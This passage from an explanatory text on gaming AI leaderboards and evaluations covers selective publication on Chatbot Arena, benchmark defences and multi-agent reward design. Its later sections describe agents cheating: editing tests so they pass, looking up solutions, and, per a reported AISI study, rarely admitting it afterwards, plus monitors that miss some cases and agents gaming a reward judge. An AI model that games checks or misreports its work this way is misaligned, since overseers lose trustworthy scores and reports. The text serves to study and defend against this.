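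*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Chatbot Arena was vulnerable to selective publication. Some companies tested many versions of a model privately and published only the one they preferred. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10 between January and March. The academic laboratories had none.

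The researchers also submitted two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The researchers disclosed that several of them work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

Arena replied that the 17-point gap between the identical copies was within the margins of error, which is true, since each score had a margin of about 20 points either way. But a company that publishes the best of many scores benefits from chance differences like this one, so the reply doesn't resolve the problem.

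The two sides also disagreed about the size of the gain. Singh and colleagues give about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another. Arena objected that their simulation used an arbitrary amount of spread, and put the gain from luck at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. A rough calculation supports a figure near Arena's. If each vote is close to a coin toss and the opponents' scores are known, the standard error is about 347 points divided by the square root of the number of votes:

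| Votes per version | Standard error (points) | Best of 10 too high by | Best of 20 | Best of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11.0 | 17 | 21 | 25 |
| 3,000 | 6.3 | 10 | 12 | 14 |
| 10,000 | 3.5 | 5 | 6 | 8 |

Arena's *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on the simulation, adds that Singh and colleagues confuse picking a lucky version with picking a better one, and argues that helping companies find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. The top-scoring version is usually both lucky and better than average. Suppose the versions' true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and luck adds noise with the same standard deviation. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(100 + 100), or about 14, and the best of twenty will score about 26 points above the average version. The reliability is 0.5, so 13 of those points are real and 13 are luck. A rival equally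 good at building models that tests only one version gets neither gain, so even the real half of the lead partly reflects access to testing.

### Making selection less profitable

Singh and colleagues recommend that Arena permanently publish every score, including scores for private versions, and allow each company perhaps three versions at a time. A limit of three would cut the bias from 1.87 standard errors to 0.85 when the versions are equally good.

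Arena chose to collect new votes instead. After the dispute, it said that if a company had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would call the score "provisional" until 2,000 more votes had come in after release. Its rules as of April 2026, in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still let companies test several private versions and withdraw them, but a privately tested model's score is preliminary until enough votes have come in after its public release. Once Arena starts testing a public model, nobody can stop the test or hold back the result.

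New votes remove the bias completely only if the old ones no longer count. Suppose a company picks the best of twenty equally good versions after 3,000 votes each, and that version's score is 12 points too high. If Arena adds 2,000 new votes and averages all 5,000, the score will still be about 7 points too high. The leave-out rule for teachers' scores applies here too, so an evaluator should choose a version on one set of results and rate it on another.

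Companies can also exploit luck by publicly releasing several nearly identical models. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that, under Arena's usual method, a company with a competitive model gains on average by adding another copy, provided there are enough models and votes. Each copy gets its own votes and so another chance to be lucky. In simulations based on Arena's scores from January 2026, one extra copy moved some models up seven or more places. The gains were larger in categories such as coding, where each pair of models had 30 votes or fewer. Gains come easily because the leading models are so close that the top one beat the 20th only 58% of the time.

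Hays and colleagues propose that each company rank its own models in advance, and that no model score higher than one its company ranked above it. Suppose a company submits two copies of a model, A and B, and ranks A first. If A scores 1052 and B scores 1069, B's score drops to 1052. If A scores 1069 and B scores 1052, both scores stand. Either way, the company's best score is A's, so submitting a second copy doesn't give it another chance at a lucky score.

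The rule can hurt honest companies that misjudge their own models. If a company ranks a weaker model first, its better model gets the lower score, and more votes won't correct this. Hays and colleagues therefore suggest applying the company's ranking only when the two models' margins of error overlap. It is still simpler to rate every model on votes that weren't used to choose it.

Outsiders can distort such rankings as well, by casting dishonest votes.

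### Tuning a model for the test

Collecting new votes doesn't help when a company has built a model to please the voters. Willison (2025) quotes an April 2025 statement in which Arena said that the Llama 4 version on its leaderboard was a model customised "to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer. That version's score could have accurately measured what voters liked, but it didn't describe the model that people could download.

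Companies with more access to the site's data can also train on it. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of it. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0% to 70%, its win rate on a related test set rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objects that the test set has only 500 questions and that a language model, not people, judged the answers. The experiment therefore shows that tuning for this style of question works, but not how many places a model would gain on the real leaderboard.

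Stanford AIMS Lab's *Design*, a textbook chapter on evaluation, sorts the defences by what the evaluator keeps secret. The simplest defence is to keep the list of tasks secret. A developer who submits often enough can still learn about hidden tasks from the scores. The Ladder algorithm limits this by publishing a new score only when it beats the developer's previous best by a set margin. If the best published score is 60% and the margin is 2 points, a new version that scores 61% leaves the published score at 60%, and the developer learns almost nothing about which changes helped. The full method also adds random noise to the margin.

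Keeping tasks hidden doesn't stop a developer from specialising in the kind of task that the benchmark uses. A developer who knows that a coding benchmark contains only Python bug fixes can train for those alone, without seeing the tasks. The chapter recommends drawing tasks at random from a broad pool, so that preparing for the test means preparing for the whole pool. The evaluator also has to correct the mix of tasks over time, since developers eventually work out what the pool contains.

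Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, asked whether competing for the same scores makes models alike. In their mathematical model, developers decide how much to invest in each ability. Developers who can improve every ability at similar cost end up with similar models, while the models of developers with different strengths can stay different. The researchers also studied 422 models on Arena. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leader and the 10th-ranked model shrank by 53%, and the gap to the 50th shrank by 66%. Developers improved most where they were furthest behind. For every extra 10 points they were behind, they improved by about 4.8 points more at the next release.

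The models still differed, though. Of 104 combinations of developer and category, 29 stayed above or below expectation in every quarter. Cohere, for example, was consistently strong in creative writing. Raman and colleagues don't claim that the leaderboard caused the convergence, because competition and model development change together.

As the leading models converge in ability, their ratings become less reliable even if nobody games them. Suppose the variance of true ability among the leaders is 1 and the variance of luck is 0.25, so reliability is 1 / 1.25, or 0.8. If the gaps between the models shrink by 60%, the variance of ability falls to 0.16 and reliability falls to 0.16 / 0.41, or 0.39. A company that picks the luckiest of twenty versions will then gain more places in the ranking than before.

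### Agents that cheat on the task

Sometimes the agent itself games the test. A coding agent might edit the tests so that they pass, or find the official solution online. This can happen even if the agent has no information that it is being rated, because training that rewards passing tests can also reward shortcuts.

AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, counts an agent as cheating if it leaves the scope of a task or does something the rules explicitly forbid. It uses a language model to search records of the agents' reasoning and actions for cheating, and treats its counts as minimums because this monitor misses some cases. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five leading models in AISI's cyber-security tests cheated without being prompted to, and that when asked afterwards, they said this was wrong less than half the time.

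Cheating can change the ranking if some agents cheat more than others, though the ranking might stay the same if they all cheated equally often. Suppose an honest agent passes 60% of tasks. Another would pass 50% honestly, but cheats successfully on a quarter of the tasks it would otherwise fail. Its pass rate is 62.5%, so it ranks above the honest agent. Running more tasks will make that wrong ranking look more certain.

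Swapping agents and rerunning the pipeline doesn't correct scores for gaming. If a coder passes tasks by editing the tests, replacing it with a model that leaves the tests alone lowers the pass rate, so the coder gets credit for the difference. A reviewer that catches the edits will appear to make the pipeline worse.

The remedies resemble Chicago's. A coding agent that can reach the test files has an opportunity to cheat similar to that of third-grade teachers who could give the test to their own pupils. An evaluator can keep the scoring tests outside the agent's environment and run them only after the agent has finished. Blocking the internet prevents the agent from looking up answers, but it also leads to underrating agents that normally read documentation online.

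Evaluators can also read the records of runs, as NIST did for several benchmarks. It used an automatic tool to find agents that had used information they weren't supposed to have, such as a leaked solution, and people checked each case of successful cheating that NIST reports. When a run looks suspicious, the evaluator can do what Chicago did and test the agent again under tighter control, ideally on new tasks of the same kind. If evaluators count runs with confirmed cheating as failures, the cheating no longer raises the agent's rating. They can also publish the cheating rate separately, which gives buyers information that the pass rate doesn't include.

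### Training agents on a team's reward

Developers also use scores to train agents. If several agents get a reward only when the whole team succeeds, some may learn to do little, though not for quite the same reason as Holmström's teachers. A school can't pay out more than it has, but a training reward is only a number, so a developer can give every agent the full team reward.

Dividing a team's reward among its agents brings back the incentive to coast. Suppose a careful review raises a five-agent team's chance of success by 10 percentage points, and success is worth 1 point. The review has to be long, and the developer deducts 0.05 points from any agent that writes a long message. If the agents split the reward equally, the review earns the reviewer only 0.10 / 5 = 0.02 points on average, less than the deduction, so training favours a short, useless review. If every agent gets the full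 reward, the review earns the reviewer 0.10 points, so training favours writing it.

Even when an agent gets the full reward, that reward also depends on the other agents' luck. If careful reviews raise the success rate from 70% to 80%, it takes about 150 runs with each kind of review for the difference to reach twice its standard error. If they raise it only from 78% to 80%, it takes about 3,300. In a big team, where each agent usually makes a small difference, training can therefore fail to reward good work because its effect is hard to detect. This may be why, in Ben-Gal and Tong's experiments, rewarding agents for the difference they made helped teams of nine but not teams of three.

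Yang and colleagues, who propose using Shapley values as rewards, also want to divide each agent's credit among its messages. Some existing training methods mark every step of a successful run as correct, which rewards pointless messages along with useful ones. Others mark everything after the first mistake as wrong, which would punish a debugger for trying to repair it. Yang and colleagues would have a judge label each message as helping the agent's contribution, harming it, or doing neither. In failed runs, they would penalise the harmful messages and reward attempts at repair.

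They argue that an agent that duplicates another's work would get almost no credit. That is right for an agent that copies its partner's answer, because it would have no answer without the partner. But if two agents find the same answer independently, the Shapley value gives each half the credit, so duplication is still rewarded. The removal test would give both no credit, which discourages duplication but also leaves neither with a reason to keep finding the answer.

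Yang and colleagues haven't tested their method in experiments, and agents could learn to game its judge too, by writing messages that look useful to it. A developer could guard against this by replaying a sample of runs without the messages that the judge rated highly and checking whether the team does worse.
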